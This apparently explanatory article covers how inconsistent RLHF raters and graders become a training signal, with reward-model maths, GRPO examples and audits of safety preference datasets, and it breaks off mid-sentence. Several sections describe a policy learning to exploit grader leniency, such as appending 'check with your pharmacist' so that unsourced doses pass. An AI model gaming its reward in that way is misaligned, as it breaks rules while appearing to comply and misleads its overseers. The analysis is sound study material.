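# What AI models learn when human overseers enforce standards inconsistently

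## How raters' verdicts become a training signal

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This does not teach them to answer questions well or to follow a company's rules about what they may tell people. Developers train for both afterwards, using examples of good answers and verdicts on answers the model writes itself. When people give the verdicts, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was central to ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 and remains one part of a longer training process.

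Many raters are paid annotators, and some are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. Paid raters work from written instructions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), these are intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and the data company agree on before work starts. The first weeks of a contract are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of those early batches than of later ones. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values.

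When two raters apply the same instruction differently, both sets of verdicts go into training, usually with no mark to show which rater was right. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines might have the rule "do not state a dose without a source". An answer must then cite a source for any dose it names, so an answer that names no dose satisfies the rule automatically.

### Scores and choices

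A rater can score a single answer, say from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), or mark it up or down. The rater can also read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers mostly train on choices and keep scores as supplementary data, according to Lambert. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but discard the strength before training.

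When a rater chooses between two answers, the "chosen" one is better than the alternative but not necessarily correct. Suppose both answers break a rule by stating a dose without a source, but one is clearer. The rater rightly picks the clearer one, and the dataset gains an example in which a rule-breaking answer is preferred.

Scores avoid that problem, but they depend on how strict each rater is. If a rater marks everything one point lower than her colleagues do, her scores will differ from theirs even though she would pick the same winner in a comparison.

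### The reward model

Training needs verdicts on far more answers than people can read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes a question and an answer and produces one number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

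$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gap counts. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

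$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}\right)$$

over all the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose three raters compare an answer that cites a source for its dose with a shorter one that does not. Two prefer the sourced answer and one prefers the short one. The reward gap that best fits these choices is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which gives the sourced answer a two-thirds probability of being preferred. The same gap would result if all three raters believed in the rule but each chose the wrong answer by mistake on one pair in three. Because the formula has one reward per answer, not one per rater, it cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from mistakes.

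Liu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes all raters share a single mechanism of preference. In practice, raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and a developer who ignores those differences can end up with biased rewards.

### Optimising the policy

The next step is to train the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

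Left to run freely, this process can carry the policy towards answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives to questions $x$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to increase reward.

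Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem. The ideal policy takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example above, raters split two to one for the sourced answer, which gave a reward gap of $\ln 2$. With that gap, training doubles the odds of the sourced answer over the unsourced one when $\beta = 1$, and multiplies them by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, when $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, the policy would almost always follow a rule that a third of raters ignore, and almost never follow one that two thirds of them ignore. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but the objective doesn't make a policy reproduce the proportions in which its raters disagreed.

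Some methods, most famously direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. They use the same Bradley-Terry link, and their standard versions also treat all raters as a single rater.

### Direct graders

Developers can also have a grader score each answer during training. The grader may be a program that compares the final result with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests, or it may be a language model, called a judge. This approach began with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and has since spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that developers rely on judges and written scoring criteria in these newer areas. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic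 work finds that machine-made preferences perform comparably.

A common algorithm for training with a grader is group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced. The policy writes several answers to one question. The grader scores each of them, and the algorithm compares each score with the mean of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

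$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean score of the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely. (One variant leaves out the division, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail.)

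Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take and the policy writes four answers, A to D. The grader scores each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A and D should pass under the written rule, so the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and A's advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. The other columns show the advantages when the grader makes mistakes.

| Answer | Grader follows the rule | Grader also accepts B | Grader rejects A | Grader accepts all |
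|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose with a source | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| B: dose, no source, "check with your pharmacist" | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C: dose, no source | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| D: no dose | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |

Accepting B, the bad answer, is a false positive, and rejecting A, the good answer, is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that a rater or grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that they reject.

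The two mistakes push the policy in different directions. After the false positive, B gains as much as A, and the policy moves towards unsourced doses that mention a pharmacist. After the false negative, only the answer with no dose gains, and a policy that moved towards it would obey the rule but be of little use to the person asking.

In the last column, the grader accepts every answer, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on what the policy learns from rewards. Leniency teaches the policy to break the rule on a question only when the grader is lenient towards some answers in the group and not others.

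Both definitions depend on what counts as a good answer. Gupta and Joshi use whatever standard the designer intends. They note that this is already a choice, because a designer who cares about sound reasoning would count a correct result reached through faulty steps as a false positive. For the dose rule, a good answer complies with the rule as written, whatever a particular rater thinks of it.

### Three patterns of inconsistency

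Suppose three raters, Ines, Tomas and Ruth, each judge 100 answers that state a dose without a source. All 300 should fail, but in each of the following cases the raters pass 60 of them, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent.

| Pattern | Ines accepts | Tomas accepts | Ruth accepts | What the accepted answers have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 20 | 20 | 20 | Nothing |
| Different severity or criteria | 0 | 10 | 50 | Mostly, that Ruth judged them |
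| Leniency toward one type | 20 | 20 | 20 | They end with "check with your pharmacist" |

**Random slips.** All three raters accept the rule and mean to apply it, but they sometimes miss a breach because they are tired or distracted. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) calls this within-person error, which shows up when the same rater gives different verdicts on the same item on different occasions. These slips are random errors, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines for graders as errors that depend on nothing in the question or answer except whether the answer is good. The paper points out that the rate of such errors stays constant throughout training. Because no phrasing makes a slip more likely, there is no pattern in the slips for the policy to learn.

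Some honest mistakes follow a pattern, though. Chew and colleagues treat item difficulty as a separate source of error, and even careful raters tend to make more mistakes on long or densely technical texts. If raters miss unsourced doses mainly in long answers, training can push the policy toward longer answers.

Raters can each be consistent and still disagree with one another because they differ in severity or criteria. Ines fails every answer that gives a dose without a source. Ruth thinks the rule is fussy and lets half of the breaches through. She has low severity, meaning that she sets a lower bar in general. Tomas is as strict as Ines but has a different criterion, because he counts "the leaflet says" as a source. Asking all three about the same answers would reveal these differences, but asking each rater twice would not, because the differences persist across trials.

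The idea of severity comes from the statistics of testing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to hate speech labels and treats it as a threshold, so a more severe rater needs more evidence before applying the label. With the dose rule, the label is "acceptable", and Ines needs the most evidence before applying it.

The effect of Ruth's leniency on the policy depends on how the developer assigns answers to raters. If the assignment is random, neither the question nor the answer indicates who will judge it, so her leniency only contributes to the average across raters. If she judges all the answers about sports supplements, the policy can learn that answers on that topic are judged more leniently.

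**Leniency toward one type of answer.** In the last row, each rater's counts are the same as for random slips. The difference appears only when someone sorts the accepted answers by content. All three raters are more lenient when an answer ends with advice to check with a pharmacist, perhaps because it sounds responsible, and 20 of every 100 answers end that way. A rater's general severity cannot describe this pattern. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of human marking, notes that such models typically hold a rater's severity constant across the people assessed, which may be unrealistic when a rater favours some of them. It adds that raters may also change during a session.

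This kind of leniency is a systematic error, meaning a wrong verdict tied to a feature of the question or answer. Egashira and colleagues distinguish it from random error because its rate can change during training as the model learns to trigger or avoid the mistake. If the model learns to add the pharmacist line after every unsourced dose, the share of breaches that pass rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, even though the raters judge as they did before.

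When raters enforce a rule unevenly, a policy trained on their verdicts might learn the written rule and stop giving unsourced doses altogether. It might instead learn the average level of enforcement and treat the rule as a mild preference that a good enough answer can outweigh, regardless of subject or wording. Or it might learn when raters don't enforce the rule, and give unsourced doses only then. The false-positive rate at the start of training can't be used to predict which of these it will learn, because the rate is the same in all three rows of the table.

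## How consistently raters apply safety standards: audits of preference data

Developers seldom publish which rater judged which answer, so outsiders have to use a few public datasets and figures from the developers' own papers to work out how consistently raters apply a standard. The most common figure is the agreement rate, which is how often two raters comparing the same pair of answers choose the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

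### Agreement between raters

The best-known figures describe practice in 2022 and 2023. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI had selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A second, unscreened group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening alone can't explain the high agreement. OpenAI also changed the standard for potentially harmful requests between stages. Raters were told to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rater who followed both instructions would have reversed some of her own verdicts.

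Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not drop workers for disagreeing with the researchers. For the harmlessness data, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 per cent of the time.

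Raters agree more when they judge one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement was 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety when raters judged the two separately, but 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall verdict. Some of the disagreement over the overall verdict probably arose because raters weighed helpfulness and safety differently.

You can't tell from any of these numbers what kind of inconsistency produced it. Suppose Ines, Tomas and Ruth judge the same 100 answers that state a dose without a source. If each of them passes 20 at random, any two will agree on about 68 of the answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If Ines passes none, Tomas 10 and Ruth 50, and Tomas's choices are independent of Ruth's, the three pairs will agree on an average of about 63. If all three pass the same 20 answers because those end with "check with your pharmacist", they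 will agree on all 100, even though this is the kind of leniency a policy could most easily learn to exploit.

### Checking verdicts against written principles

To find errors that raters share, an auditor needs a standard from outside the group. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) built one for two safety datasets. They audited about 2,400 test pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected, and 16,400 from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

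Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so Buyl and colleagues took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up a chatbot's principles with public input. The principles include "be helpful", "reject cruelty", "avoid professional advice" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers and each principle, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o which answer followed the principle better. GPT-4o could also reply that neither answer clearly followed it better.

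The replies put each pair into one of three classes:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

In a conflict, somebody has to decide which principle wins, and a rater who does so is using legitimate discretion. Indifference gives the rater nothing to go on. Only a consensus settles which answer is better, so Buyl and colleagues call a verdict arbitrary when it contradicts one:

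$$\text{arbitrariness} = P(\text{chooses the answer the principles reject} \mid \text{consensus, and a preference stated})$$

Between 15 and 20 per cent of the pairs were conflicts. The researchers computed arbitrariness on the consensus pairs for the human raters, reward models trained on their verdicts, and two small language models before and after RLHF with those reward models. They also tested three commercial or larger models without modifying them.

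| Who or what chose between the answers | Arbitrary on HH-RLHF (%) | Arbitrary on PKU-SafeRLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, overall verdict | 28.9 | 14.4 |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 |
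| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The human rate on HH-RLHF is twice that on PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF raters had almost no rules, while the PKU-SafeRLHF raters worked with 19 categories of harm and had to rank an answer that fell into none of them as safer than one that fell into any. Firmer rules may explain some of the difference, although the two datasets also contain different questions and answers.

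"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for some of these verdicts, because no rater on either project had seen the 21 principles. A rater could contradict the principles while following all her instructions.

### Do trained models copy the inconsistency?

The reward models' rate of arbitrary verdicts on HH-RLHF was about 22 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent for human raters, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it was only about one point below the human rate. If the arbitrary verdicts were random slips, both gaps should be much larger, because most raters would still favour the better answer and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs should average most of the slips out.

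One explanation is that raters depart from the principles in ways that depend on the text, and the reward models learned this pattern. Another is that the reward models made their own mistakes. They predicted the raters' choices on unseen pairs with only 75 per cent accuracy on HH-RLHF and 78 to 79 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. The published rates can't show which explanation is right, because a reward model could contradict the principles as often as its raters do, but on different pairs.

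Conflicts between principles give better evidence that reward models copy raters. For every two principles that clashed, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the raters sided with each, then used the counts to rank the principles. HH-RLHF raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle won every time. The researchers then compared rankings by the share of principle pairs they ordered differently. Identical rankings would differ by 0 per cent and unrelated ones by about 50 per cent. The rankings of the reward models the researchers trained differed from the raters' by 14 to 21 per cent, so the models had learned much of how the raters settled conflicts.

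On this test, the language models trained with those reward models did not move measurably closer to the HH-RLHF raters. Llama-3's distance from the raters was 69 per cent before RLHF and 71 per cent afterwards, and Mistral's went from 39 to 44 per cent. Both changes are within the margin of error. The arbitrariness rates also barely changed.

This is weak evidence that a policy avoids learning its raters' inconsistency. The researchers showed each language model two answers and asked which was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write answers. A policy could learn a habit from its reward model without changing how well it chooses between other people's texts. The baseline results also look odd. Buyl and colleagues write that Llama-3 and Mistral contradict the consensus over half the time, but Mistral did so on only 8 or 9 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs, compared with about 60 per cent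 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Such a large difference between two safety datasets suggests that the result depends heavily on how a small model handles the question format.

### GPT-4o as the reference

All these rates depend on GPT-4o having judged each principle correctly. When it misapplied a principle and the rater was right, the disagreement counted as the rater's error. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle can take discretion. They report checking whether GPT-4o's judgement changed when the two answers swapped places. It did in 0.7 per cent of cases in HH-RLHF and 3 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF, and they removed those cases. They report no comparison with people's judgements of the same principles. GPT-4o's own score of under 1 per cent doesn't show that its judgements were correct, because the test compares it with its own judgements.

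One example in the paper shows how this could go wrong. A user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. One answer explains the difference between inequality of wealth and inequality of opportunity, and the other asks the user a question. GPT-4o judged the question better on "avoid professional advice", although neither answer gives any. Five other principles favoured the explanation, so the pair was classed as a conflict and the mistake didn't count against the rater. But a consensus needs only one principle that favours an answer. If the other five had favoured neither, the rater who preferred the explanation would have been classed as arbitrary.

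How much of the human rate could come from such errors? Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted GPT-4o's consensus on 9 to 16 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7 to 8 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, which gives a rough idea of how often another capable reader would differ. If GPT-4o named the wrong answer on 10 per cent of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF, and its errors were unrelated to the raters', the true human rate $h$ would satisfy

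$$0.9h + 0.1(1-h) = 0.289$$

which gives 23.6 per cent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an error rate of 7 per cent would bring the human figure down from 14.4 to 8.6 per cent. Most of the HH-RLHF result would survive errors on this scale, while two fifths of the PKU-SafeRLHF result would disappear.

### The same rater on similar questions

Buyl and colleagues treated everyone who had labelled a dataset as one rater, so their figures can't separate people who contradict each other from people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradict themselves in two datasets that record who gave each score.

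In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 user requests for harm, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The raters saw a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100, and used their own values for everything in between. They had no common rule to enforce, and they judged requests, not a model's answers.

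The simplest test of consistency is to compare a rater's scores for the same exchange. In PRISM, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange with the same model differed by at least 15 points. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 44 can't be used to estimate how often raters repeat their scores. Their wider count for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer, and different answers to one question may well deserve different scores.

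The second test used pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words. One researcher judged that the harm data contained three such pairs. A rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7 per cent of the time.

Rewording the request affected the average score very differently in two of the pairs. In one pair, a person asks how to find weaknesses in an app, and the request mentions either a security researcher or the person's own studies. More than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points between the two versions, but the changes cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. In the other pair, both versions ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. About a quarter of raters changed their score by over 30 points, mostly in the same direction. The version that mentions ignoring alarms averaged 80, and the one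 that mentions maximising power output averaged 65. Adding more raters would not remove that difference. A model trained on these scores could learn that the request is less harmful when it mentions maximising power output.

### The 13-point gap

For the third test, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 150 requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, using three language models that had to agree on each label. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme with at least five requests:

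$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores requests on the same theme more similarly than randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. Most raters averaged below 1, and the distribution was continuous, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

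The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half. Across all raters, the ratio and the average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. If so, treating all raters alike makes the combined standard more lenient than the one the more consistent raters would set.

But consistent leniency can produce the same result. Suppose Ines and Ruth each score five severe requests about self-harm, five mild ones and ten about everyday matters. Ines gives 100 to everything about self-harm and 0 to the rest. Ruth, who is more lenient, gives 100 only to the five severe requests. Both apply their thresholds consistently. Ines's scores on self-harm are all the same, so her ratio is 0. Half of Ruth's are 100 and half are 0, so they vary more than her scores as a whole, and her ratio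 is above 1.

The harm dataset makes this more likely. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from benign to clearly harmful, and favoured intermediate ones when choosing the final 150. Requests on the same theme can therefore deserve quite different scores. Some of the 13 points may reflect differences in strictness between raters who are each consistent, and the paper doesn't separate the two causes.

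### Filtering raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. To get majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per request and treated a score of 50 as the boundary between harmful and not harmful. The counts in the appendix don't match that percentage. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from only the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3 per cent, and drawing from only the less consistent half flipped 11. The reported figure may add the two counts together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent. A developer who removed the less consistent half would see 11.3 per cent of verdicts flip.

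Even that doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent raters were also stricter, so filtering makes the standard stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering, or giving inconsistent raters less weight, would improve one.

The researchers tested whether age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse or psychological measures predicted the ratio, which would let developers spot inconsistent raters in advance. None had a clear effect. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as differences between raters. Traits were, however, weakly related to severity. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores and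 more educated people gave lower ones, but traits alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

To find out how consistent a rater is, a developer therefore has to test that rater's verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At 50 cents a verdict, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats would catch random slips, but not a lasting difference in criteria such as Tomas's.

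### Changes in a rater's state

A rater may also judge differently late in a shift or after hours of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such effects. They use "rater state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

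They argue that such a shift would not average out if it pushed many raters the same way. Suppose strain affects 20 per cent of verdicts and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer in those cases. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

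Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their verdicts carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any rater's state or shown that it changed a verdict. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they note that there is little evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require records of what each rater saw and when, which developers keep private.

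The planned pilot study would instead test models, giving 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model, and measuring how quickly and how strongly the answers offer emotional support. The results could show whether these measures work, but not whether strained raters caused any difference between the versions. In fact, GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new answer pairs used to train the second version.

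## One reward model trained on two standards: the helpful and harmless dataset

Raters judged one part of the HH-RLHF dataset on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness. A developer who trains one reward model on the whole dataset gives it the question, the answers and the rater's choice, but not which standard the rater used. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out mathematically what such a model learns, then tested the result on a modified version of HH-RLHF.

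### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that affects a verdict but is not an input to the reward model. They write $u(a,z)$ for how good answer $a$ is in context $z$. Within any one context the rater always chooses the better answer, and a tie counts as half a win for each. A dataset that leaves out $z$ therefore shows $a$ beating $b$ with probability

$$p(a,b) = P_z\left[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_z\left[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\right]$$

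The context $z$ might be the rater's identity. Ines and Ruth disagree about how good an answer with an unsourced dose is, and the reward model is trained on both verdicts without their names. The context might also be the rater's instructions. A rater chooses the detailed answer about picking a lock when asked which is more helpful, but chooses the refusal when asked which is more harmless. The definition also covers the day of the week or a momentary lapse of attention, so it includes random slips, differences in severity, and leniency toward one type of answer.

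Context stays hidden only if nothing in the question or answer reveals it. If Ruth judged all the answers about sports supplements, for example, the topic would reveal it. This mattered in the experiment.

### Ranking by Borda count

The main theorem concerns a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. Under those conditions the model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist. For $n$ candidate answers,

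$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

This is the average probability that $a$ beats a candidate drawn at random, with a half for the case where it meets itself.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the best-fitting model, an answer that wins more of its comparisons on average must have a higher reward. Suppose a fitted model predicts that an answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, but it actually wins 70 per cent. Raising the answer's reward would improve the fit, so the model was not yet the best fit. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average must therefore match its actual average, and an answer with a higher predicted average always has a higher reward.

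The ranking depends on which answers are in the pool. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows this with five people ranking three colours, and the same numbers can apply to the dose rule. Suppose two strict raters rank a sourced dose first, no dose second and an unsourced dose last, while three lenient raters rank the unsourced dose first, the sourced dose second and no dose last. Each cell in the table shows how many of the five raters prefer the answer on the left.

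| Answer | Against sourced dose | Against unsourced dose | Against no dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced dose | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Unsourced dose | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| No dose | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

The reward model ranks the sourced dose first, although three of the five raters prefer the unsourced one. If the policy never produced the answer with no dose, the unsourced dose would win by three votes to two. The reward model would then give the higher score to the answer that breaks the rule, even though the raters were just as lenient before.

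Developers often replace several raters' verdicts with the majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is another voting rule, known as Copeland's rule. In the table, the answer with the unsourced dose beats both other answers three to two, so training on majority verdicts would also put this rule-breaking answer first.

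Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. When every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this property. But a real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so it can't freely adjust one answer's score without changing others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred it.

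### How the ranking departs from average benefit

A reward model can fail to rank answers by how much they benefit people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are in this group, and the benefits are as follows.

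| Answer | Benefit to high-income users (80%) | Benefit to low-income users (20%) | Average benefit | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Explains the grant | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 20% |

Explaining the grant has the higher average benefit but loses four comparisons in five, so the reward model scores responses higher when they omit the explanation. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of omitting it by about a million.

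The Borda count goes wrong here because it averages an answer's position in each person's ranking and ignores the size of the benefit. A low-income student who gains eight points from reading about the grant counts the same as a high-income student who loses one point.

The Borda count can also reject the answer with the highest average benefit when a majority prefers that answer. In another of the paper's examples, 60 per cent of raters get a benefit of 10 from answer A and the rest get nothing. For answer B, 90 per cent get 3 and the rest get 1, while everyone gets 2 from answer C. A has the highest average benefit, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it to either alternative. But 90 per cent prefer B to C, which lifts B's Borda count to 0.60, just above A's 0.57. An option can also have the highest total benefit without being best in any single context,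 and *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a case where such an option loses the Borda count by 3 points to 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. Option 1 has the highest average value, but by the formula its Borda count is only 0.55, compared with 0.89 for option 0.79. The model's learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

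Hidden context can shift an answer's value above or below its average. If these shifts are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit, except under some unusual distributions. Random slips don't change the order either, as long as raters choose correctly more often than not, because they pull every win rate toward one half by the same proportion. Leniency toward answers that end with "check with your pharmacist" fails the same-distribution condition because it raises some answers and not others. The helpful and harmless standards also fail it, since they diverge most on dangerous questions.

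Average benefit isn't always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, and the Borda count gives those people less weight. But the Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as an open problem, with candidates including an average, a separate estimate for each subgroup or person, and a robust aggregate. When there is a written rule, the developer instead wants only the verdicts of raters who apply it, and a reward model trained without data on who made each judgment has no direct way to pick those out.

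### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even a better method can't, in general, recover average benefit from the same data, as an example with two answers proves. Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 3 for half of the raters and worse by 1 for the other half, so B is better by 1 on average. Now suppose instead that B is better by 1 for half and worse by 3 for the other half, so B is worse by 1 on average. The raters split evenly in both cases, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish the two cases.

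That proof assumes people who never waver. Real people are less predictable when they care less, which might seem to give a method something to work with. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied users who each follow their own Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit, multiplied by a constant $k$, in place of the reward gap. Benefits lie between 0 and 1, and a larger $k$ means more predictable choices. If each user makes only one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best achievable average benefit exceeds what the method achieves by a factor of at least

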